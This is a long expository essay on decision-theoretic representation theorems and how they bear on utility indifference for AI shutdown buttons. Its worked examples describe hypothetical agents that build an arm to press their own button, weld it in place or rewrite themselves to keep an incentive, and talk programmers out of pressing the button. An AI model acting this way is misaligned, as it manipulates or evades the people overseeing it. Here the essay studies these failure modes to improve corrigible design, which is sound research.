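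The theorem applies to a set of propositions that is closed under "not", "and" and "or", including "or" with infinitely many parts. The set must be *atomless*, meaning that every possible proposition can be divided into more specific ones, for instance by adding the result of another coin toss. The agent ranks all the propositions except impossible ones. These preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and obey two further axioms.

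The first is *averaging*, which applies when $A$ and $B$ can't both be true. If the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, "$A$ or $B$" must rank between them. If $A$ and $B$ are equally good, "$A$ or $B$" must rank equal to both. A student who prefers a distinction to a plain pass should therefore rank "I pass" below a distinction and above a plain pass.

Averaging is much weaker than the sure-thing principle. In the exam example, studying was worth 8 with a pass and −2 with a fail, while idling was worth 10 with a pass and 0 with a fail. Averaging requires only that "I study" rank between −2 and 8, and "I idle" between 0 and 10. The student can therefore prefer studying, as he should if it makes a pass much more likely.

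The second axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose the student thinks an exam on Monday and an exam on Tuesday would be equally good, each with a value of 5, and a cancelled exam would be better, with a value of 10. He compares "Monday or cancelled" with "Tuesday or cancelled". If Monday has a probability of 0.1, Tuesday 0.4 and cancellation 0.1, the first is worth

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.2} = 7.5$$

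and the second is worth (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 10)/0.5 = 6. He prefers the first because the less likely Monday is, the more "Monday or cancelled" suggests a cancellation. He would be indifferent only if Monday and Tuesday were equally probable. Impartiality requires that if he is indifferent in this comparison, he also be indifferent when he replaces cancellation with any other proposition that is incompatible with both days, such as a postponement to December.

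Jeffrey admitted that impartiality has little appeal of its own, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome agrees that it is unsatisfactory to explain an axiom using the expected-utility theory it is supposed to support. But he points out that P4 has the same defect, since Savage's test with bets also presupposes that people weight utilities by probabilities.

Bolker proved that preferences obeying all these conditions have a probability function $P$ and a function $\nu$, which may be negative, such that the agent ranks propositions by their *desirability*

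$$V(A) = \frac{\nu(A)}{P(A)}.$$

Both functions add up over incompatible propositions. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, it follows that

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

An act is one such proposition. "I study" is equivalent to "I study and pass, or I study and fail", so the formula weights the two results by their probabilities given that the student studies. This is Jeffrey's rule from the exam example, and the rule gives the same value on every partition. It doesn't restrict how the agent believes the states depend on the acts.

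### How much the preferences leave open

Savage's axioms determine an agent's probabilities completely, while Bolker's usually do not. The table gives two descriptions of an agent whose work may go well, go badly, or end early because somebody presses the button.

| What happens | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes well | 0.20 | 3 | 0.32 | 1.875 |
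| Somebody presses the button | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Work goes badly | 0.30 | −2 | 0.18 | −3.33 |

Both descriptions produce the same ranking of these propositions and of every proposition formed by joining them with "or". For example, "the work goes well or somebody presses the button" has a desirability of 0.86 in the first description and 0.73 in the second, so it ranks just below "the work goes well" in both. But in the first description the agent thinks failure is more likely than success, and in the second the agent thinks it is less likely.

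The descriptions agree because the second makes success more probable but less desirable, and failure less probable but more undesirable. The product of probability and desirability is 0.6 for success and −0.6 for failure in both. In general, Bolker showed that $P$ and $V$ represent the same preferences as

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[c\,V(A) + d], \qquad V'(A) = \frac{a\,V(A) + b}{c\,V(A) + d},$$

where $ad - bc$ is positive, the expression in square brackets is positive for every possible proposition, and the new probabilities add up to 1. The table uses $a = d = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.2$.

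Broome notes an exception when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case $c$ must be zero, since otherwise the bracketed expression would be negative somewhere. The preferences then determine the probabilities, and determine the desirabilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Savage's theory excludes unbounded utilities because an agent could combine them into a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory doesn't have to include that gamble, because it doesn't let people attach arbitrary probabilities to outcomes.

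The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this weak uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they have traditionally wanted to infer beliefs from preferences. It does little harm to utility indifference, because every permitted change preserves the ranking of propositions, so an agent indifferent under one description is indifferent under all of them. But the size of the correction term does change. To make a press as good as successful work, designers would have to add 3 in the first description and 1.875 in the second, so they must calculate the correction with probabilities and desirabilities from the same description.

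### Utility indifference as a ranking of propositions

The agent with the 2015 correction term ranks each act $a$ by how well its normal work would go given no press. If $V_N$ is the desirability function for normal work, this is a ranking by

$$V_N(a \text{ and no press}).$$

When a Jeffrey agent learns that $E$ is true, its new value for any proposition $X$ is its old value for "$X$ and $E$". The indifferent agent therefore ranks its acts exactly as an ordinary agent would after learning that nobody will press the button.

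The correction makes "$a$ and a press" and "$a$ and no press" equally desirable. The act $a$ is the proposition that one or the other is true, so by the averaging axiom it has the same desirability as each of them, and this doesn't depend on the probability of a press.

This ranking fits Jeffrey's theory even though it violates Savage's P2. In the example behind the violation, a press on heads was worth more to the agent if tails would pay 10 than if tails would pay nothing. In Savage's theory, the outcome "press" has a single utility. In Jeffrey's, "I choose the first act and there is a press" and "I choose the second act and there is a press" are different propositions, which may differ in desirability. An analyst using Savage's theory could also include the act in the outcome's description, but would then have to consider impossible acts, such as choosing the first act and getting an outcome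 that includes having chosen the second.

The ranking's fit with the theory is only a weak point in its favor, because at any one time designers can assign whatever utilities they like to the agent's complete possible worlds, and the resulting desirabilities will satisfy averaging and impartiality. The theory does, however, exclude propositions with probability zero. If an act makes a press certain, "$a$ and no press" has no place in the ranking and the correction is undefined, which is the zero-over-zero problem from Holtman's car factory.

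Broome's distinction between valuation and decision helps explain what is wrong with building an arm that presses the button on tails. In his example, you and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. You get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose your twin has a 90 per cent chance of choosing as you do. Then the desirability of being nice is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But you can't influence your twin, and you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does. Broome concludes that you should be nasty, although it would be good news to learn that you were going to be nice.

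Similarly, 10 is the right desirability for "I build the arm and nobody presses the button", because learning that this is true would be good news about the coin. The agent's mistake is to use this value to decide whether to build the arm.

### Learning changes the utilities

In Jeffrey's theory, learning changes an agent's probabilities but not its utilities for complete worlds. If two propositions both imply that a coin landed heads, learning that it did can't change which of them the agent prefers, because for each proposition $X$ of the two, "$X$ and heads" is the same proposition as $X$.

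The correction term violates this rule if the agent recalculates it from its current beliefs. Suppose normal work is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, shutdown is worth 0, and the programmers press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 whatever the coin shows. Before the toss, the expected value of work without a press is 5, so the correction is 5. If the agent sees the result before the programmers decide, the correction rises to 10 on heads or falls to 0 on tails.

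| What happens | Utility before the toss | Utility once the agent has seen the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 10 | 10 |
| Heads, press | 5 | 10 |
| Tails, no press | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, press | 5 | 0 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers "heads and no press" to "heads and a press". After seeing heads, it is indifferent between them. No choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ alters a ranking, so the agent's utilities themselves have changed.

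Such an agent can end up worse off by its own standards however the coin lands. Suppose it can spend 4 on an arm that presses the button on tails, and the arm is just unreliable enough to keep the averages defined. Building the arm scores about 10 − 4 = 6 and watching scores 5, so the agent builds it. If the coin then lands tails and the agent recalculates before the arm moves, it no longer gains anything from a press, so it will scrap the arm for as little as 0.1. It gets 6 on heads and −3.9 on tails, whereas watching would have given it 10 and 0.

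A more far-sighted agent would foresee this and weld the arm in place, or rewrite itself to stop recalculating. Armstrong reported a related instability in stratified indifference, where the agent may want to replace its own decision rule. Designers can't solve the problem just by forbidding recalculation, because the correction has to be updated as the agent's prospects change.

Correcting each history separately removes the inconsistency in this example. If a press on heads is worth 10 and a press on tails is worth 0 from the start, seeing the coin changes neither utility. The utilities then stay fixed as long as the agent updates its probabilities by conditioning on what it learns.

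This works if the correction depends on how the coin landed. If it depends on what the agent has seen of the coin, the agent may still prefer not to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. The evidence isn't free for this agent, because looking changes how much it will receive after a press.

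### Joyce's theorem and the role of supposition

Bolker's theorem supports evidential decision theory, since desirability uses probabilities conditional on the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armendt presented a representation theorem for causal decision theory in 1986. But Joyce (1999) still considered the lack of an adequate theorem to be causal decision theory's main foundational weakness. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* proves one in Bolker's style that can serve both theories.

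Joyce's theorem takes probability and preference under a supposition as its basic notions. An act's value is the average utility of the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs the act. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* shows that different kinds of supposition yield several well-known theories. Conditioning on the act yields evidential decision theory. Supposing the act counterfactually, or while holding the probabilities of Lewis's dependency hypotheses fixed, yields versions of causal decision theory.

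To make the probabilities unique, Joyce also uses the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. The preferences in the table with two descriptions of one agent didn't settle whether the agent thought success more likely than failure. If the agent judges failure more likely, this rules out the second description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites a result by C. Villegas which implies that a full set of such comparisons determines the probabilities in this setting. One can see roughly why if the propositions include long series of fair coin tosses. An agent that considers success less likely than one head but more likely than two heads in a row gives it a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and longer series narrow the range further.

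A theorem that uses this extra information does not derive beliefs from choices alone. Joyce does not regard this as a defect, because he thinks nobody should expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine a person's beliefs.

Utility indifference fits naturally into Joyce's framework because the agent ranks its acts on the supposition that nobody presses the button. The 2015 agent supposes this by conditioning, while an agent that reasons by intervention supposes that someone outside keeps the button from being pressed. The two agents have the same goal for their normal work and the same beliefs about the coin, so they differ only in how they suppose. Causal utility mixing, which gives fixed weights to a press and to no press, is harder to fit in because it adds values from two incompatible suppositions.

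In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) makes the probabilities unique in another way, by adding conditional propositions such as "if the coin lands heads, I keep working". Savage's acts then become combinations of conditionals, and Savage's and Jeffrey's formulas apply to different kinds of proposition within one theory. The combination "if heads, I keep working, and if tails, I shut down" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 by Savage's formula, while "I build the arm and nobody presses the button" is worth 10 by Jeffrey's. The theory requires an unusual logic because it sets the degree of belief in "if $X$ then $Y$" equal to the probability of $Y$ given $X$, which David Lewis and others proved impossible if conditionals behave like ordinary propositions.

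None of these theorems lets designers identify an agent's causal beliefs unless they already know how it supposes things. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont address this by starting from preferences over interventions of the kind Pearl studies. They show that if these preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can identify the agent's causal judgements from them.

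### Should an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

Jeffrey and Joyce allow "I build the arm" to have a probability while the agent is still deciding whether to build it. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz do really generalize Savage's decision model*, objected that an adequate decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts available to the agent. He thought it absurd to be uncertain about something one can do or not do as one pleases.

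One of his arguments is that such probabilities play no part in the decision, because the agent picks the act it likes best, however likely it thought that act was. This is also true of Jeffrey's formula. If the agent becomes twice as confident that it will perform an act, and nothing it expects from the act changes, then $\nu(A)$ and $P(A)$ both double and the desirability stays the same. But a belief can exist without affecting the choice at hand. A student who thinks it 60 per cent likely that he will study can use that figure to work out his overall chance of passing, even though he should ignore it when he decides whether to study.

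Spohn also argued from betting. He would presumably accept a bet that paid him 30 marks for watching a particular film and refuse one that paid 5 marks, whatever he had to pay if he didn't watch it. His willingness to bet on his own act would therefore reveal nothing about its probability. Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, replies that the stake would matter if it were 10,000 marks and nearly all the bettor's money, because something could always prevent the bettor from seeing the film.

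Ledwig draws on Jeffrey, who treated acts as attempts that make a result more probable. Someone who tries to hit a bullseye, for example, may miss even in perfect conditions. On Spohn's theory, an ordinary prediction such as "I probably won't wear shorts next winter" is reinterpreted to mean that the speaker probably won't be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best. Ledwig objects that "I probably won't run 100 metres in 9 seconds next year" can't be understood this way. Running that fast would certainly be best at the Olympic Games, but the speaker still couldn't do it.

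These examples show that people rarely have full control over what they achieve. Spohn could answer that the real act is setting out for the cinema or starting to run, which the agent does control. Joyce has a better reply to the argument from betting, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A bet on one's own act may change the act's probability, as a thermometer may change the temperature of the liquid it measures. This is a reason not to measure the probability with bets, but it doesn't show that the act has no probability. The agent that bet on its own shutdown button similarly affected the event it was betting on.

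Isaac Levi, another critic, held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that agents have no degrees of belief about an act while deciding whether to perform it. Oddly, this implies that if I am confident on Monday that I will order coffee on Tuesday, my belief disappears while I read the menu and returns once I have chosen. The standard rule for learning, conditioning on new evidence, doesn't allow beliefs to vanish and reappear. It seems more plausible that I still have the belief but shouldn't rely on it when I choose.

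If agents do have beliefs about their acts, Savage's theorem covers only some of their beliefs, because it assigns probabilities to sets of states and not to acts. In the exam table, it assigns no probability to "I study" or "I pass", although the student has definite opinions about both. "I pass" is not a set of states because in the state "passes only by studying" the student passes if he studies and fails if he idles.

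The same gap appears in other theorems that treat acts as functions from states to outcomes, even if they allow the probabilities of states to depend on the acts. It arises if there is even one state in which the agent could either perform an act or not, and without such a state the agent would have no choice to make. So these theorems can't by themselves establish that all of a rational agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Spohn could reply that nothing is missing because beliefs about acts don't exist, but he would then have to accept that the belief about coffee disappears.

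Jeffrey's framework includes these propositions, but the preferences it relies on are harder to observe. It is easier to see which of two bets an agent takes than to see whether it would prefer the coin landing heads or somebody pressing the button, when it can bring about neither. Anyone who wants to explain beliefs and desires in terms of behaviour may therefore still prefer a theorem like Savage's.

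### Agents that reason about themselves

In 2025, alignment researchers argued that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent should be able to consider any proposition it can understand, including ones about its own choices and beliefs. It also shouldn't have to rank things it considers impossible, such as a coin toss that decides whether there will be a nuclear war. Savage's theory meets neither requirement. The first requirement matters, for example, for an agent with a shutdown button, which may need to predict what it will do after a press or what a copy of itself has already done.

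Designers can use Jeffrey's framework without accepting evidential decision theory. They can represent what the agent believes and wants with Jeffrey's propositions and probabilities, and add a separate rule for choosing acts, such as one that uses causal supposition.

Jeffrey's ranking leaves out any proposition the agent gives probability zero, which can also be a problem. If an agent reads its own code and becomes certain that it will leave its button alone, "I disable the button" drops out of the ranking, and the agent can no longer compare disabling the button with leaving it alone. Designers could make the agent give every available act at least a small probability, or have it use Joyce's causal supposition, which moves probability to worlds where the agent disables the button, even if those worlds had none before.

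## Theorems with a separate probability for each act

Jeffrey and Bolker use one probability function for acts, states and outcomes. Other theories give each act its own probability function, which doesn't assign probabilities to acts. The agent with the shutdown button is an example, since each of its first acts has its own probability of the button being pressed. Such a model is easy to write down, but it is harder to prove that an agent's preferences determine the probabilities, because there are many functions to find instead of one.

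### Fishburn's model

Peter Fishburn proposed the simplest version in 1964. It has a set of acts, a set of outcomes, a utility function $V$ on the outcomes, and a probability function $P_A$ for each act $A$. The expected utility of $A$ keeps its general form, $\sum_c P_A(c)\,V(c)$.

Spohn compared this model with its rivals and considers it the most natural and satisfactory. It removes two of Savage's restrictions. The probabilities can differ from act to act in any way. Each outcome also includes the relevant facts about the world, so lemonade on a hot day can be worth more than lemonade on a cold one.

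Any problem in Savage's form fits the model if each outcome is a pair of a state and a consequence. If the walker leaves the umbrella at home, "rain and wet" has probability 0.6 and "no rain and dry" has 0.4. Putting a problem from the model into Savage's form requires states like the three in the exam example. Spohn would rather do without them, because they consist of statements about what would happen if the agent chose one act or another.

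Spohn thought the prospects for a representation theorem were poor. Deriving a single probability function from preferences already seemed hard, and this theorem would have to derive a whole family of them, one for each act. Balch and Fishburn proved such a theorem by using chance devices with known, objective probabilities. Spohn objects that this assumes many of the agent's beliefs at the start.

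### Luce and Krantz's conditional decisions

Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, tried to let acts influence events in a different way. Someone who decides to fly can't have a car crash on the way. Luce and Krantz therefore represent an act as a function $f_A$ that assigns outcomes only to the states in some event $A$, namely those compatible with the act. The agent ranks these functions, called *conditional decisions*. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, two decisions $f_A$ and $g_B$ combine into one, whose expected utility is

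$$U(f_A \cup g_B) = P(A \mid A \cup B)\,U(f_A) + P(B \mid A \cup B)\,U(g_B).$$

This resembles Jeffrey's averaging formula, and it still uses a single $P$.

Spohn asks which states are compatible with flying. They are exactly the states in which the agent flies, so $P(A)$ is the probability that the agent will fly. Spohn's principle rules out probabilities for acts. The difficulty remains even if no event in the model describes an act, as long as some event depends on one. In the exam example, the student's probability of passing is 0.7 if he studies, 0.2 if he idles and 0.5 overall. These numbers imply that he gives studying a probability of (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6.

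Spohn therefore reads $f_A$ as an ordinary act, defined on all states, which the agent evaluates as if it had learned that $A$ is true. A follower of Savage can do the same by conditioning on $A$, so the theory gains nothing on the side of probabilities. But Luce and Krantz define expected utility directly on conditional decisions, without first giving each consequence a fixed utility. Spohn proves that, under a fairly weak structural condition, their expected utility is an average of values that depend on the state and the consequence together. For finitely many states,

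$$U(f_A) = \sum_{s \in A} P(s \mid A)\,V(s, f_A(s)).$$

So the theory generalises Savage's by letting utilities depend on the state, as when the value of lemonade depends on the weather. It doesn't let the probabilities of states depend on the agent's acts, which is the generalisation Luce and Krantz intended.

This finding depends on Spohn's principle, so someone who accepts probabilities for acts could keep the original reading. The theorem's other assumptions make that awkward, though, because they require decisions defined both on states in which the agent flies and on states in which it drives, and nobody can choose such a decision.

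### Bets on events the bettor can influence

In *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987), the economist Jacques Drèze describes an archer about to compete at the Olympics. The archer is indifferent among three \$100 bets: on winning, on losing, and on a coin landing heads. By Savage's test, winning and losing each have a probability of 1/2, and the archer should remain indifferent at any stake. But with \$100,000 bet on losing, the archer may miss on purpose.

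Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance. Drèze quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark that insuring a building against fire for more than it is worth may encourage carelessness or even arson.

*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the example of a manager who bets on promotions. She decides whether her own employee is promoted, so she can give that promotion any probability from 0 to 1. By advising a colleague, she can give a second employee's promotion any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. A third employee works for a stranger, and the manager thinks this employee's promotion has a fixed probability of 1/2. Suppose using her influence has no drawback for her and she cares only about her average winnings. The table gives these for a prize of \$100.

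| Bet | Her own employee | Colleague's employee | Stranger's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| On promotion | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Against promotion | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| A coin picks one of these bets before she acts | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| A coin picks one of these bets after the promotion is settled | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In every column she is indifferent between betting on the promotion and betting against it. Savage's test would therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to each of the three promotions, but only the third has that probability whichever bet she holds. The test can also give contradictory results. She would rather bet either on or against the promotion of her colleague's employee than on a coin landing heads, so the test implies that the promotion and its absence are each more than 50 per cent likely.

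A bet on an event reveals only the highest probability she could give it. As Baccelli shows, these highest probabilities rank events the same way whatever the prize, so Savage's axiom P4 holds as long as influence is free. (It failed in the earlier example because interfering with the button had a cost.) But P2, the sure-thing principle, fails even when influence is free.

Two bets illustrate this. They pay the same if the stranger's employee isn't promoted. If that employee is promoted, the first bet pays 50 if the manager promotes her own employee and nothing if she doesn't, and the second has these payoffs reversed.

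| What both bets pay if the stranger's employee misses out | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| 40 if she promotes her own employee, 30 if not | **45** | 40 |
| 10 if she promotes her own employee, 100 if not | 50 | **75** |

In the top row, she promotes her employee if she holds the first bet, for an average of 50 and 40, and doesn't if she holds the second, for an average of 50 and 30. In the bottom row, she doesn't promote her employee with either bet, because not promoting gives her a chance of 100. The first bet then pays nothing when the stranger's employee succeeds. The payoffs the bets share affect how she uses her power, and therefore which bet she prefers.

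### Learning which bet one holds

Drèze recovers the bettor's beliefs by varying when she learns which bet she has. In the last two rows of the promotions table, a coin toss decides whether the manager has bet on a promotion or against it. If she can influence the promotion, she wants the toss to come first so that she can act on the result, because if it comes after she acts, she wins half the time whatever she does. The order makes no difference when the bet is about the stranger's employee, whose promotion she can't influence.

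Anscombe and Aumann's version of Savage's theory has an axiom that excludes moral hazard. It requires people to be indifferent to whether a coin toss that chooses between two bets takes place before or after the state is known. Drèze replaces it with two weaker axioms: nobody strictly prefers the later toss, and the order doesn't matter if one of the two bets has the same payoff in every state. A person who holds a constant bet has no reason to influence the state, so until the toss she can act as if she held the other bet.

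Drèze combines these axioms with the standard ones for choices among lotteries, and assumes that the bettor ranks prizes in the same way in every state and isn't indifferent to everything. It follows that the value of a bet $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max_{p \in \Pi} \sum_s p(s)\,u(b(s)),$$

where $b(s)$ is the prize in state $s$ and $\Pi$ is a closed, convex set of probability functions. Intuitively, $\Pi$ contains a function for every way the bettor could act, including choosing at random among her options.

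The proof treats the value of a bet as a function of the utilities it yields in each state. The first axiom makes this function convex. The second makes it proportional, so that halving all the utilities halves the value. A function with both properties is the maximum of a set of weighted sums, and the other axioms ensure that the weights can be probabilities.

The preferences determine $\Pi$ completely and $u$ up to a choice of zero and unit. For the colleague's employee, the bet on promotion shows that the manager can raise the probability to 3/4, and the bet against it shows that she can lower it to 1/4. The set does not show which of her acts leads to which probability, or what she would expect if she had placed no bet.

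The theorem doesn't cover costly influence, such as when the agent gives up some of its work to prevent a press. Drèze also excludes people whose abilities depend on the stakes, such as an archer who shoots badly when nervous. The theory takes the probabilities of coin tosses for granted, as Balch and Fishburn's did.

Baccelli derives the same formula in Savage's framework, without coins of known probability. A well-known theory of cautious choice describes a person who considers several probability functions and judges each bet by the one least favorable to it. Baccelli reverses one of the theory's axioms, so that the person judges each bet by the most favorable function instead. The manager's bets are therefore the same as those of an optimist who has no influence over anything. To tell the two apart, an observer would need other evidence, such as how often the promotions happen.

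### Karni's actions, bets and effects

In *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World*, Edi Karni (2005) drops the states and makes the bettor's actions explicit. What a bet pays depends instead on an *effect*, such as the person's state of health. An effect plays the role that a state does for Savage, except that the person's actions can change how likely it is. Karni derives a unique probability function for each action, together with a utility function for combinations of wealth and effects.

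Karni starts again because Savage's axioms yield a single probability function only on the assumption that a given outcome has the same utility in every state, and no choice among bets can test this assumption. Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar if somebody presses its button and receiving one if nobody does. It may think the two events equally likely and value the dollar equally in both. Or it may think a press four times as likely as no press and value the dollar a quarter as much if the button is pressed. Both possibilities fit its choices, which depend only on the product of probability and utility.

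*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) uses life insurance as an example. People may well be more averse to risking money paid after their death, perhaps because they can cope better with losses while they are alive.

The later theory, in Karni (2008), *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, adds observations. For example, a person might get the result of a cholesterol test, and then choose a diet and an insurance policy. The diet is an action, the person's later state of health is an effect, and the policy is a bet on it. The person ranks *strategies*, which specify an action $a_x$ and a bet $b_x$ for every observation $x$, including the case in which no news arrives. The value of a strategy is

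$$\sum_x \mu(x)\Bigl[\sum_\theta \pi(\theta \mid x, a_x)\,u(b_x(\theta), \theta) + v(a_x)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the probability of the observation, which doesn't depend on the action because the observation comes first. $\pi(\theta \mid x, a_x)$ is the probability of effect $\theta$ given the observation and the action. The utility of a payment can depend on the effect. $v(a_x)$ is what the person gains or loses directly from the action, such as the unpleasantness of a diet.

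Karni makes the usual assumptions that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and applies a weaker version of the sure-thing principle to observations. How strongly the person prefers one payment to another, given an effect, must not depend on the action or the observation. Information that the person can't use must be worthless. The remaining axioms concern *constant-utility bets*, whose payments offset the difference that the effects make to the person's utility. These bets make it possible to separate probabilities from utilities, as an example with two actions shows.

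An agent can leave its shutdown button alone or try to talk the programmers out of pressing it. Its work has a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 otherwise. Each dollar it receives has a utility of 1 if nobody presses the button and 0.5 if somebody does. Talking lowers its utility by 1. The probability of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it talks, but if it has seen a programmer frown, the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.2.

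| Bet | Observation | Leave the button alone | Talk | Gain from talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | no news | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Pays nothing | frown | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Pays \$20 after a press | no news | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Pays \$20 after a press | frown | 10 | 9 | −1 |

An observer who knows none of these numbers, but can see which strategies the agent prefers, can still measure the gain from talking. The observer finds out what the agent would give up, after some other observation, to be allowed to talk after this one. With no payment, the gain depends on the frown, because talking helps by changing the probability of a press. With \$20 after a press, the agent doesn't care whether anybody presses the button, so only the cost of talking is left, and the frown doesn't affect it. Karni uses this pattern to identify a constant-utility bet.

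A bet that pays \$22 after a press and \$1 otherwise produces the same pattern. So an extra \$2 after a press is worth as much as an extra \$1 without one.

The observer then sees which payments the agent will exchange. If the agent leaves the button alone, it will give up \$1 if there is no press for \$2 if there is one. If it talks, it will want \$18 for the same \$1. An observer who assumed that a dollar always had the same value would conclude that the probability of a press was 1/3 if the agent left the button alone and 1/19 if it talked. Correcting for the lower value of money after a press gives the true probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1.

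Karni's theorem requires more than this example contains: the actions must vary continuously, there must be at least two possible observations besides "no news", and every bet must be as good as some constant-utility bet. If the axioms also hold, the preferences determine a unique joint probability function over observations and effects for each action. The observer must also be able to see the actions. Baccelli objects that this requirement departs from the usual problem of moral hazard, in which an insurer can't see how careful its customers are.

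Influence over the effects doesn't always make the probabilities unique. Suppose the programmers may press the button in the morning, in the afternoon or not at all, and that the agent can change these chances but always considers the first two equally likely. The same choices among bets also fit a description in which an afternoon press is three times as likely as a morning one, the utilities after a morning press are doubled, and those after an afternoon press are cut by a third. Baccelli uses a case like this to correct a claim by Drèze and Aldo Rustichini that influence over every state is enough for uniqueness. Drèze correctly says in his 1987 paper that the agent must be able to bring about as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. Karni similarly requires that the actions vary the probabilities in enough different ways.

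### Insurance and the correction term

None of these theories yields an agent that disregards its influence over an event. Fishburn's formula uses the probabilities that the act produces. Drèze's bettor always tries to bring about whichever outcome pays best. Without a payment, Karni's agent talks the programmers out of pressing the button because doing so gets it 8 instead of 5. Designers can use the theorems to work out what such an agent believes about its influence, but they have to change its rewards to make it indifferent.

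Designers also could not confirm that an agent disregards its influence by checking that its bets obey Savage's axioms. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that an agent can obey them all while its probabilities and its utilities both depend on the act. Suppose a bet pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent whose utility is proportional to the payoff, and who gives the states fixed probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, considers this bet as good as 25 for certain. A second agent believes that it can shift the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and its utility under this bet is the square root of the payoff. Its expected utility from the bet is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which equals its utility from 25 for certain.

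Baccelli suggests that the change in the utility function could represent the disutility of the agent's efforts. With suitable adjustments for every other bet, the second agent makes all the same choices as the first. The adjustments must match exactly, which would be a strange coincidence in a real agent, but because such an agent is possible, the axioms alone can't rule out influence.

The theories of Drèze and Karni contain utility indifference as a special case. Both measure an agent's beliefs using bets that leave the agent nothing to gain from influencing the event. The \$20 payment in the example serves as a correction term. It makes pressing the button worth 10, the same as not pressing, so the agent does not press it.

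Such a payment has to fit the agent's real utilities. If the designers thought that a dollar was always worth 1, they would pay \$10 after a press, but this would be worth only 5 to the agent, which would still prefer talking, at 8.5 against 7.5. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni 2002) describes the same danger in contracts, where an employer who ascribes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a worker may offer incentives that lead the worker to act against the employer's interests. Designers who write the agent's utility function can avoid this mistake, but those who have to infer a trained system's goals from its choices could easily make it.

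Baccelli objects to identifying beliefs in this way on more philosophical grounds. Even if the probabilities are unique, each describes what the agent expects if it acts in a certain way, and there may be no principled way to derive a single opinion about the event itself. This is a serious problem for an observer who wants to adopt the agent's opinion. It matters less for a correction term, which uses the agent's expectations given a particular act.

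However, a correction term needs probabilities for the right effects. "Press" and "no press" are enough only if the value of uninterrupted work is fixed. If that value also depends on a coin, with heads worth 10 and tails worth 0, there are four effects. A constant-utility bet would make all four equally good, so the agent would have no reason to put effort into its work. Designers want the agent to be indifferent to a press but still prefer good work to bad.

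The 2015 correction can overcompensate the agent for a button press, which creates the incentive that Arrow's remark suggests. Suppose the agent's work is worthless if a coin lands tails. If the agent builds an arm to press its button on tails, the correction compensates it as though the work were good, so it gains from the press as an owner gains from burning down an overinsured building. Correcting each history separately limits the compensation to what the interrupted work was worth.
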